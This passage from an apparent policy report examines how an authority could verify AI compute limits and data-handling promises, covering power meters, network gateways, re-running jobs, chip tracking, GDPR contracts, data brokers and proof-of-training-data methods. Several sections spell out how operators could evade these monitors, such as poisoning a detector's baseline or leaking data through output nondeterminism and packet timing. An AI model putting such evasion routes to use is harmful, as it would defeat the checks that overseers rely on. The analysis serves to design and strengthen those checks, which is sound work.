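A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If the authority has a 95% chance of detecting a violation at a known site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheat will build a hidden one.

A hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its operator declares jobs that account for 92% of them. The table shows how much work could go undeclared if the chips run at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed.

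| Where the work could hide | Chip-hours | Chips running all month | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the undeclared 8% | 576,000 | 800 | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| In declared jobs that really took 10% less time than the operator claims | 662,400 | 920 | 9.4 × 10²³ |
| At a hidden site with 2,000 chips | 1,440,000 | 2,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

In one month, the undeclared 8% could account for more than twice the computation that trained GPT-3, though only about 4% of outside estimates for GPT-4. Part of the gap will have an innocent explanation, such as broken chips or pauses between jobs. But an operator that left the same share undeclared for a year could use it to do about 10²⁵ operations, nearly half the estimate for GPT-4. The authority therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours over time, as well as check each month against a limit.

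An operator that overstates running times could hide even more computation than the declared gap. Repeating part of a job on trusted chips confirms its result, but not how long the operator's chips needed to produce it. To catch overstated times, the authority has to estimate how long the job would take on that cluster if run efficiently. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

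Some chips will also do non-AI work, such as climate modelling, which leaves no weights to compare. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell such work from training and would have exempted some chips from logging. Every exemption adds to the total computation left unexplained. An authority can at least ask whether a claim of non-AI work is plausible, and it would have reason to question an AI company that reported spending $1 billion on weather forecasts.

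### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, of checking all four claims. An authority could combine several, so that a cheat who defeated one would still face the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they used | Products exist, but probably not secure enough against a state |
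| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Needs research, and the strongest version needs new networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate the total work, and trusted chips re-run parts of the declared jobs | Needs research, sensors and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
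| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other treaties |

Only the layers that rely on people are ready. They need little new technology, and they can expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because someone has to tamper with the chips or write the false transcript. Frontier AI work has involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254.

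It's unclear how well these methods would work against a government that selected a small, loyal team and watched it closely. Companies may also need fewer engineers as AI systems take over more of the work. An authority that had to start next year should still begin with methods that rely on staff, because Baker and colleagues expect that a capable cheat could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably.

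With network taps and sensors, states would not have to replace insecure chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But these devices measure the chips only from outside, which leaves a margin of error within which someone can cheat.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so measuring a cluster's electricity use might show how much it computed. Two studies from November 2026 tested the limits of this method.

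The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, and the operator controls all of these. Suppose a declared job has 100 operations, and an honest operator might use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy on each. The authority has to accept any reading up to 100. A cheat does the job for 80 units and has 20 left. If hidden operations cost 0.5 each, it can do 40 of them without raising the reading above 100. In general, leaving aside cooling and other overheads,

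hidden operations ≤ (highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) × declared operations ÷ cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a perfect meter couldn't exclude, as a share of the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case the share was 116%, which is possible because hidden work in an 8-bit format can run twice as fast as declared work in a 16-bit one. The worst case combines assumptions that may not all hold at once on a real machine, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%.

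The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the authority re-run the declared work under the conditions it had observed. If that share applied to the site with 10,000 H100s, it would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, nearly twice what could fit in the undeclared 8%. A power meter therefore has to be combined with re-running to be a useful check.

A meter may work better for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the authority first records the electric current while a chip does permitted work, then later looks for departures from that recording. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also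 caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point is the original recording, which the authority makes on the operator's hardware. An operator that secretly trains a model during the recording makes the detector treat training as normal. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and detection of one type of hidden training fell to zero. The permitted work set off no alarms, so the authority would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Testing the detector with undisguised training didn't expose the fault either. The authority would have to supervise the recording very closely. The experiment also used a small model on one chip and an operator that didn't adapt to the detector, so the 99.9% is probably a best case.

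Metering a whole building's power is cheaper but gives less detail. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection only, because climate simulations and financial models can draw power in much the same way as AI training. But training often produces a regular pulse in power use, because the chips compute and exchange results in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses this pulse to look for training that has been declared as inference, but points out that an electrical filter tuned close to the pulse's frequency would remove it.

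### Recording traffic at the gateway

Another way to limit hidden work is to record everything that enters and leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends the authority only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic. The authority later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching traffic inside a secure facility and show that its declared jobs account for it. With 3,200 random challenges, the authority has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

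Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light into two identical copies, let the operator see everything that goes to the authority. They also let both sides check what the gateway does to outgoing traffic. An operator could hide messages in unused parts of the data packets or in their exact timing, so the gateway overwrites the unused parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. When it needs random numbers, each side contributes half of the process that generates them, so neither can choose the result.

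The design makes some large assumptions. The gateway has to be the only way for data to leave the building, so someone must also guard against hidden radios and signals sent through the power lines. The operator has to store a vast amount of traffic for as long as the authority might ask for it. The secure facility also has to be able to reproduce the declared jobs, which is a separate problem.

Nobody has built the gateway yet, so its overhead hasn't been measured. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at that speed with modified network switches, so the gap may not be hard to close. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers' pay for several months. One of their examples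 holds packets for 10 milliseconds, which a person using a chatbot wouldn't notice.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Re-running a job doesn't always reproduce the same text, so the authority has to allow small differences, and an operator can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per chip per second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The site with 10,000 chips would need about 46 days at the same rate per chip.

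The gateway also doesn't stop hidden work. It makes the results hard to take out, which is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to steal or sell a model, but less of one for an operator that wants to know which of ten research ideas worked best, since that answer fits in four bits.

### Measures inside a data centre compared

An authority may want only to show that a known site isn't contributing to a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares several ways to do this.

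| Measure | Does the authority's check need the developer's code? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips and watch them on camera | No | Doesn't show what they compute |
| Switch the chips off | No | Stops useful work too |
| Re-run parts of declared jobs | Yes, inside a trusted data centre | Both sides have to trust that data centre |
| Classify work from power use and other outside readings | No, or only while recording a baseline | Operators can disguise training |
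| Limit the data links between groups of chips | No | Obstructs some permitted work |
| Add a secure processor beside each chip | Depends on the check | Someone has to develop it and convince both sides that it is safe |

According to the report, limiting data links is the most promising option if states need a method soon. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cabling and leave cameras to watch it.

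Some invented numbers show why this might work. Suppose each group has an outside link of one gigabit a second. Serving text at 2,000 tokens per chip per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, would use about 0.4 gigabits a second, which the link can handle. Training one large model across many groups requires them to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a single exchange would take 27 minutes. Ordinary training needs a great many exchanges, so the run would be too slow to be practical.

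The limit would also hinder legitimate services that handle images or video. Training methods that compress the updates or exchange them less often would make it less effective, and a ban would give developers a reason to improve those methods. Still, rewiring a building is much easier to check than a developer's account of its own code, and the limit is probably the best of the measures for a treaty that has to start with existing hardware.

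Readings taken from outside the chip look much weaker on their own, because a developer might accept 20% slower training to make it resemble inference. According to the report, at least one version of a secure processor that sits beside the chip should take less than two years to design and test, and operators could then fit it to existing chips.

### Trade secrets and trusted clusters

Shavit proposes that the authority initially receive only hashes of the training transcript, because developers will object that the transcript itself contains almost everything a competitor could want. The developer later loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection, where the authority's tests run. The authority supplies and protects the chips, and the developer controls what leaves the cluster. If each test returns only a pass or a fail, a thousand tests reveal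 at most a thousand bits, whereas the weights of a large model take up terabytes.

This should satisfy many companies dealing with their own government, which can often demand confidential records anyway. Rival states would be harder to satisfy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments might one day guard this code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. They might then prefer slow data links, which give inspectors access to the building but not the code.

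Building a cluster that both sides trust may also be difficult. The simplest way to repeat a job is to use the same type of chip, but the authority may suspect that the chip's maker has hidden a flaw in it. Imitating the chip in software would avoid this problem, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

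### Arithmetic that does not repeat

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips add many numbers in an order that can change from run to run, so an honest developer's transcript may not exactly match a rerun.

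The authority can allow a margin of error, but a cheat can exploit it. Making the arithmetic repeatable would be better. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already gives identical results when the hardware, low-level software and number of requests processed together stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for repeatable calculations in a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. This makes the objection much weaker than it was in 2023, at least for inference. Operators would still have to record exactly how they grouped their requests, and the authority would need matching hardware or an accurate imitation of it.

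### What the checking costs

Re-running everything would double the computing bill, but re-running a sample would cost much less. To repeat 1% of the declared work at the site with 10,000 chips, the authority would need about 66,000 chip-hours a month. That is the monthly output of 92 chips and would cost about $130,000 at $2 per chip-hour, compared with $14.4 million for the whole site.

The developer also has to store each checkpoint, which may take up terabytes, until the authority has finished with it. Pausing one chip to copy its weights can hold up all the others working on the same model. Developers' tolerance for overhead limits how many segments the authority can re-run. Shavit thought they would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than 20%.

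Sensors could be the larger expense. Putting one on every chip would require millions of devices, and both sides would have to inspect them all. Putting one on every server rack would be much cheaper but would make it easier to hide computation. That tradeoff might be acceptable if the authority only wants to find very large runs, but much less so if new methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation.

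### Undeclared sites

Like signed reports from chips, this accounting covers only the chips the authority knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends dealing with the rest by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023, according to Shavit. An authority could count the chips as they left each plant and record every later owner in a register. If some chips went missing, the last recorded owner would have to explain where they went. Random inspections would show whether the register was still accurate.

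Tracking works much less well for chips that companies have already sold. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The undeclared 8% in the worked example was equivalent to 800 chips, so the smuggling estimate is about 175 times as large. The smuggled chips are presumably spread among many owners, and some of the chips may be less powerful than H100s. Even so, an authority with a limited budget would probably gain more from finding missing chips than from reducing the unexplained share at a cooperative site from 8% to 4%.

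Satellites can spot construction, and infrared images can show the heat from a large data centre, but neither reliably distinguishes an AI site from an ordinary one. An owner could also put the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Hiding them this way would probably involve more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the site.

### Training across several sites

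A developer could also divide a prohibited run among many sites, each with too few chips to attract attention. Suppose 20 sites like the one in the example each leave 8% of their chip-hours unexplained. The unexplained share is equivalent to 16,000 chips, which could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, most of the compute used to train GPT-4. An 8% margin is therefore far too large when one government controls all 20 sites, even though it is reasonable for a single site.

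Shavit proposes treating all the sites as if they had one owner and sampling from the combined total, which takes many more inspections. Excluding small sites from monitoring also becomes risky, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that several sites of around 5,000 chips could eventually do a large run together.

But the sites would have to exchange updates, and a gateway would make that very difficult to do in secret. At the leak rate Cankaya and colleagues estimate, the site with 10,000 chips could send out about two megabits a second, so a single 200-gigabyte update would take more than nine days. The developer could compress the updates or send fewer, but the run would be practical only if that cut the traffic enormously. The developer would do better to use sites the authority hasn't found, because they would have no gateway.

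## Companies that hold data under someone else's rules

Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count chips, so data laws rely heavily on contracts. A company that hands over data gets a promise from the recipient about how it will treat the data. If the recipient passes the data on, it has to get a similar promise from the next company. These promises are easy to make, and the company that collects them often has little reason to check whether they are kept.

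### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes controllers from processors. According to the *Guide for Processors* (2017) from CNIL, the French data regulator, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions.

Suppose a hospital stores its scans with a cloud company, which hires a firm abroad to label them. The hospital is the controller, the cloud company is its processor and the labelling firm is a sub-processor. Article 28 of the regulation lets the hospital use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of compliance, a phrase that Fieldfisher's *Article 28* reproduces from the UK version. The two sides also need a written contract, with terms such as these:

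- The cloud company uses the scans only as the hospital has instructed in writing, unless a law requires something else.
- It gets the hospital's written permission before it hires the labelling firm. If the hospital has given general permission for sub-processors, the cloud company has to announce any change so that the hospital can object.
- It imposes the same data protection duties on the labelling firm, and answers to the hospital if that firm breaks them.
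- It gives the hospital the information needed to show compliance, and allows audits and inspections.
- When the service ends, it deletes or returns the scans, whichever the hospital prefers. Perkins Coie's *GDPR Article 28 Checklist* notes an exception for data that the law requires the processor to keep.

If the cloud company trains its own model on the scans without permission, the law treats it as a controller for that use, and the company needs its own legal basis.

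The hospital is the target of some duties and an intermediary for others, because it has to supervise the cloud company. In the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024* (2024), the EU's data regulators jointly concluded that a controller such as the hospital should have the identity of every sub-processor readily available, however long the chain. The controller also remains responsible for verifying that each one offers sufficient guarantees, although it doesn't have to read every contract.

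The model contract in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) lets the controller inspect the processor's premises or send an independent auditor, and take the processor's existing certifications into account. A hospital is unlikely to send inspectors to a large cloud company's data centres, so it will usually read a report from an auditor that the cloud company chose and paid, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Under the model contract, the processor also certifies that it has deleted the data.

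A processor that breaks Article 28 risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also risks compensation claims and losing the client. In the chip cases the customer may want the intermediary to break the rules, but the hospital wants its processor to follow them, so most processors have a commercial reason to comply. That reason is weaker if the data is worth more to the processor than the client's fees, as a large collection of scans might be to a company developing medical AI.

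### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department uses contracts to keep Americans' data away from foreign governments. Its rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and some due diligence, audit and reporting duties followed on 6 October, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Schellman's *Why Data Protection Is Now a National Security Matter* (2025) explains that the rule also applies to "covered persons", including people and companies with certain ties to those countries. A company that is at least half owned by a covered person also counts as a covered person, wherever it is based.

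The rule covers data about the US government in any quantity, and other sensitive data above a threshold. A company has to add up its transactions with the same foreign party over 12 months. Encrypting the data or removing the names doesn't exempt it.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
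| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

A US company may not sell or license this data to a country of concern or a covered person, or give them access to bulk genetic data through other commercial deals. But it can hire a covered person as a vendor or employee, or accept some investments from one, if it meets security requirements the government issued in January 2025, which the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page lists. These include access controls, logs, and measures such as encryption or masking to stop the covered person from reading identifiable data. A Chinese-owned contractor could therefore maintain a US insurer's servers but not read its customers' medical records.

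The rule relies on contracts to limit resale. If a US data broker sells location records to an advertising company in Ireland, it must get the buyer to promise in the contract not to resell them to a country of concern or a covered person. The broker must also report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. But the buyer could break the promise by sending one file, and the broker would probably never find out. The broker could also lose a customer by reporting a suspicion.

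Companies that make restricted deals face closer checks. According to FTI Consulting's *National Security Meets Data Security* (2025), they must verify their vendors' identities, record how the data moves, and have an independent auditor certify their compliance. The company hires the auditor, but the Justice Department can demand the records and investigate for itself.

The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so a broker that sells one for $1 million keeps nearly all of it as profit but risks a $2 million fine. Under the earlier deterrence condition, that fine doesn't deter the sale if the chance of punishment is below about 50%. A wilful breach can also carry up to 20 years in prison, which probably worries managers more than the fine.

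### Cambridge Analytica's certificates

Facebook relied on a recipient's promise in the best-known case of this kind. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, created a Facebook personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's settings at the time let it collect data about their friends too. Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules for app developers by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the data might cover up to 87 million people.

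*The Guardian* reported on the transfer in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and asked everyone involved to certify that they had deleted the data. Kogan certified this in June 2016, but Cambridge Analytica didn't sign a formal certificate until April 2017, 16 months after the article. Facebook accepted these statements without inspecting any computers.

In March 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Observer* reported that copies of the data still existed. Facebook then sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office, but the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner, asked them to leave so that it could do its own search. The following month Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook had considered the case closed and should not have taken Cambridge Analytica's word that the data had been deleted.

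Facebook had little reason to look harder, because finding leftover data would have created a scandal, while a signed certificate let it close the matter. Outside supervision didn't help much. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to hire an assessor to review its privacy controls every two years. The assessor, PwC, reported that the controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017, when most of these events took place.

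The penalties came later and varied enormously:

- In October 2018 the Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, the most that the law in force at the time of the breach allowed. Facebook earned that much in under ten minutes. It later dropped its appeal and paid without admitting liability.
- In July 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty for this and other breaches of the 2012 order.
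- The same month, Facebook agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $100 million. The regulator had accused it of telling investors that data misuse was only a possibility when it already knew of a case.
- In December 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action by users.

Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018, so further penalties could do little to it. A British court fined its affiliate SCL Elections £15,000 in January 2019 for ignoring an order from the regulator. Facebook had far more to lose than the company whose certificate it accepted, but it seems to have recognised this only after the press found the data.

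### What happens when someone asks a data broker

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. California makes brokers register and gives residents the right to see their data, have it deleted or stop its sale. Because the state publishes the register, researchers can send requests to every broker on it and count how many reply.

*Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), the first of two studies from the University of California, Irvine, tested whether data brokers honor people's right to see the data held about them. One of the researchers sent requests under their own name to 454 brokers between late 2024 and early 2025. The law gives brokers 45 days to answer, or 90 if they announce an extension. In total, 259 brokers answered and 195 never did, including 69 that had confirmed receiving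 the request. Of the brokers with an online form, 72% answered, compared with 42% of those that took requests by email.

The researchers chose access requests because a broker can claim to have deleted data without proving it. The drawback of access requests is that brokers need to know who is asking. Forty-five brokers asked for sensitive details, such as an identity document or a social security number. Of the six that received the researcher's full social security number, only two answered.

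The second study, *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2026), tested deletion and the right to stop sales. Between October and December 2025, the researchers sent requests in the names of two invented people.

| Request | Requester | Brokers contacted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| See my data | A real person | 454 | 259 answered |
| Delete my data | An invented man | 322 | 97 reported a result |
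| Stop selling my data | An invented woman | 358 | 34 confirmed by email, 66 found no data |

Fewer brokers ignored the request than the low deletion figure suggests. Many apparently treated the "thank you" page after an online form as their answer, and some may have suspected that the request was fake. A broker that deletes data immediately could reasonably confirm it on screen, but if the message is vague, the person who made the request can't tell whether the broker deleted anything.

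About eight data brokers told an invented man that they had deleted his data, although they had nothing to delete. They may have sent everyone the same automatic message, but then the message isn't evidence that they deleted real people's data either. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to invented people.

Neither study could show whether brokers delete real data. van Kempen and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with real identities and following each deletion request with an access request. This would catch careless brokers, but a dishonest one could falsely claim it had found no data.

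Brokers also have to publish how many requests they receive. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers in 2025 and found that only 9% reported everything required. Those that published figures claimed to have fulfilled more than 80% of most types of request. The researchers compared these figures with the ones brokers had given the state for the same year, and only 27 of 457 matched exactly. Some mismatches probably come from confusing instructions, but the state can't rely much on either set of numbers.

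The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces these duties, and people usually can't sue brokers themselves. Until recently a broker risked little by ignoring a request. The agency has few staff, and Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that the law sets no fine for failing to publish the figures. A broker that doesn't register can be fined $200 a day, which may explain why brokers take registration more seriously.

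### California's single deletion request

The researcher who sent the deletion requests spent about 25 hours asking brokers one by one. California's Delete Act of 2023 created a single website for such requests, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Residents have been able to use it since January 2026, and registered brokers have had to act on the requests since August.

A resident proves that they live in California and enters details such as their name, date of birth, email addresses and phone numbers. Each broker must collect the list of requests at least every 45 days, compare it with its own records, delete what matches and report the outcome of each request. The ordinary right to deletion covers only data that a company collected from the person. The brokers' duty also covers data from other sources and inferences about the person, but not data that the law exempts.

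The penalty is also much heavier, at $200 a day for each request a broker fails to carry out. A broker that ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days could owe $60 million. Brokers no longer benefit from making their forms hard to find, because the requests don't go through them.

The platform also gives the agency its own record of who asked for deletion. If one broker reports finding 40% of the people on the list and a similar broker finds 2%, the agency can ask why. It could also plant test identities in data that brokers buy, then add those identities to the list. Both methods would be more informative than a broker's annual total. But neither could rule out a copy kept elsewhere, and technical proof of deletion is much harder.

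From 2028, brokers will need an independent audit every three years and will have to give the agency the results if it asks. The Act doesn't have the agency assign auditors, so brokers will presumably choose and pay them. Even good audits will leave other gaps. A company that never registers doesn't receive the list, and the agency warned in December 2025 that some brokers were trading under names missing from their registration. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found apparently unrelated brokers with identical privacy policies, which might mean one business was operating under several names.

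By early December 2026, brokers had completed fewer than three 45-day cycles. The studies described here all collected their data before the brokers' duty began, so they don't show whether the platform works, but they provide a baseline for anyone who repeats them.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI training and other uses, which parts of a site they may read. The file doesn't block access, so a crawler that ignores it can usually collect the pages anyway. EU copyright law gives these requests some legal weight by letting rightholders opt their work out of data mining, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect those opt-outs.

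Website owners often don't decide for themselves whether to opt out of AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries for opt-outs (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). The share that opted out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic, where 78% of the opt-outs came from the default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies. The opt-out appeared on 60–95% of a company's sites when the company turned it on by default, and on at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. A developer might therefore argue that many opt-outs don't express the rightholder's wishes, but the same argument would apply to most sites that haven't opted out.

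The figures on whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt come mostly from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge those crawlers for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites in the second quarter of 2025 were for pages disallowed by robots.txt, about four times the earlier rate. Digiday reported TollBit's fourth-quarter figure as 30%, but another press account reported 13%.

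For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified had reached forbidden pages on European sites with such restrictions. Fetchers varied widely, and some reached forbidden pages on about half the sites that named them (Fernandez 2026, *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*). The 15% figure counts fetchers, whereas the 2025 figures count requests, so comparing them doesn't show that behaviour improved.

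The true rate could be lower than TollBit reports, because the company has a commercial interest in making crawlers look badly behaved. It could also be higher, because TollBit can count only the bots it recognises and may miss crawlers that disguise themselves as human visitors.

Companies also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. OpenAI argues that when ChatGPT fetches a page to answer a user's question, the user has requested the page, so the file may not apply. In December 2025, it removed a commitment to obey the file on such visits from its documentation. PPC Land reports that Perplexity takes the same view and that Google describes some of its fetchers in a similar way, while Anthropic says that all its bots obey the file. Some of what TollBit counts as disobedience is therefore open policy, closer to resistance than to evasion.

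Website owners can check their server logs, but these don't show what a developer did with a page after collecting it. If an owner blocks a crawler, it may return under another name. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's duty to respect reservations. That is a serious threat to developers that crawl for training data, but the Commission would need evidence of a breach, and much of it is in the developer's own records.

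### Oracle and TikTok

A stronger approach is to have another company hold the data. TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance, began trying this in the United States in 2022 under a plan called Project Texas. Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would host Americans' data, monitor what left its servers and inspect the app's source code. A separate TikTok subsidiary would control who could see the data.

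Oracle had much better evidence than a certificate. It could see traffic leaving its own machines, and it could build the app from the code it had inspected. But it could not easily tell what all the code did. The Justice Department told a court that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a full review to take three years, during which ByteDance would keep changing it. The department also objected that the plan still relied on trusting ByteDance. Monitoring a server doesn't stop an authorised employee from reading data and passing it on, and in January 2024 press reports described managers telling staff to share US data with ByteDance colleagues outside the approved channels.

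The government rejected the plan as inadequate. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. After several postponements, the parties completed a deal on 22 January 2026 that moved Americans' data to a new joint venture. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of the venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, along with TikTok's US advertising and online shopping businesses.

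Oracle still hosts the data and, as the "trusted security partner", is now responsible for auditing the joint venture's compliance with security terms agreed with the government. The joint venture is retraining the recommendation algorithm on US data, and Oracle is to review the code. The parties did not publish the security terms when the deal closed, so outsiders could not judge how much access Oracle had or what it had to report.

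Oracle is therefore inspecting a company that it partly owns and that pays it for hosting. In 2024 it warned shareholders that losing TikTok's business could reduce its revenue and profits. If it reported a serious breach, it could lose hosting income and reduce the value of its stake. But if Oracle concealed a breach and someone else exposed it, Oracle would risk its reputation and its large contracts with the US government. That risk is probably a stronger deterrent than any a small auditor faces.

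The legal penalty is of limited use against poor auditing. The 2024 law allows a fine of $5,000 per user for companies that host an app under prohibited foreign control, or $850 billion for 170 million American users. The fine doesn't cover missing a leak, and a court would hardly impose one that large for poor auditing. The government could also find Oracle hard to replace, since it would have to move the data and train another inspector on the code. The government's best protection would be to have a second inspector with no stake in TikTok, paid from a separate fund, repeat a random sample of Oracle's checks.

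## Testing claims about data use and deletion

Even an independent inspector needs some way to tell whether a company's claims about data are true. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example sends 10,000 patient notes to its cloud company, which also develops medical AI. The company might later claim any of the following:

- We trained our model on this data and nothing else.
- We did not use your data.
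- We have removed your data.
- We ran the audit on the real model and the real data.

Each claim needs different evidence, and some of them are much easier to disprove than to prove.

### Proof of training data

A developer can support a claim about everything that went into a model with a training transcript, but a dishonest one might construct a second transcript, with harmless data, that ends in the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make this harder by taking the order of the data out of the developer's hands. Their procedure has five main steps:

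1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes, together with a random number of its own, into a single number called the seed.
2. Public formulas turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the data. The developer leaves the last items in that order out of training, for use as a comparison.
3. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the authority the transcript.
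4. The authority recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
5. The authority runs quick tests on every segment between checkpoints, then repeats the training for a few segments, including any that look suspicious.

If the developer later changes even one character of the data, the seed changes, which completely changes the order of the data. A dishonest developer also can't design fake data to push the weights in a convenient direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that data.

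The quick tests rely on memorisation. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage by comparing the model's error on an item with its average error on items left out of training. In a genuine transcript, the advantage jumps at the checkpoint right after the model saw the item. Checkpoints that a developer fakes by blending two real ones don't show this jump.

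The authority can use the same measure to detect data that the developer declared but skipped. It calculates how much the advantage rose for each item over one segment, then finds the level that 10% of the left-out items fall below. Items the model trained on should rarely fall below that level, but skipped items would behave like the left-out ones, so about 10% of them would. If 3% of the declared items fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 30% of them. It may have skipped none, so the authority would re-run the segment to find out. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this test distinguished complete training from training that skipped as little as 5% of a segment.

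Added data is harder to catch, because the authority can't test items it doesn't know about. It has to look for an unusually large change in the weights in one training segment and then re-run that segment. This worked when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary text. It would not catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and a developer could hide a larger amount by skipping some declared data to make room.

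The hospital's notes would probably go unnoticed. At 500 tokens each, they come to 5 million tokens, about 1% of one segment in the GPT-2 experiment and a far smaller share of a modern training run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It is better suited to an authority checking whether a developer trained on a large body of prohibited material. The quick tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and re-running segments adds to that.

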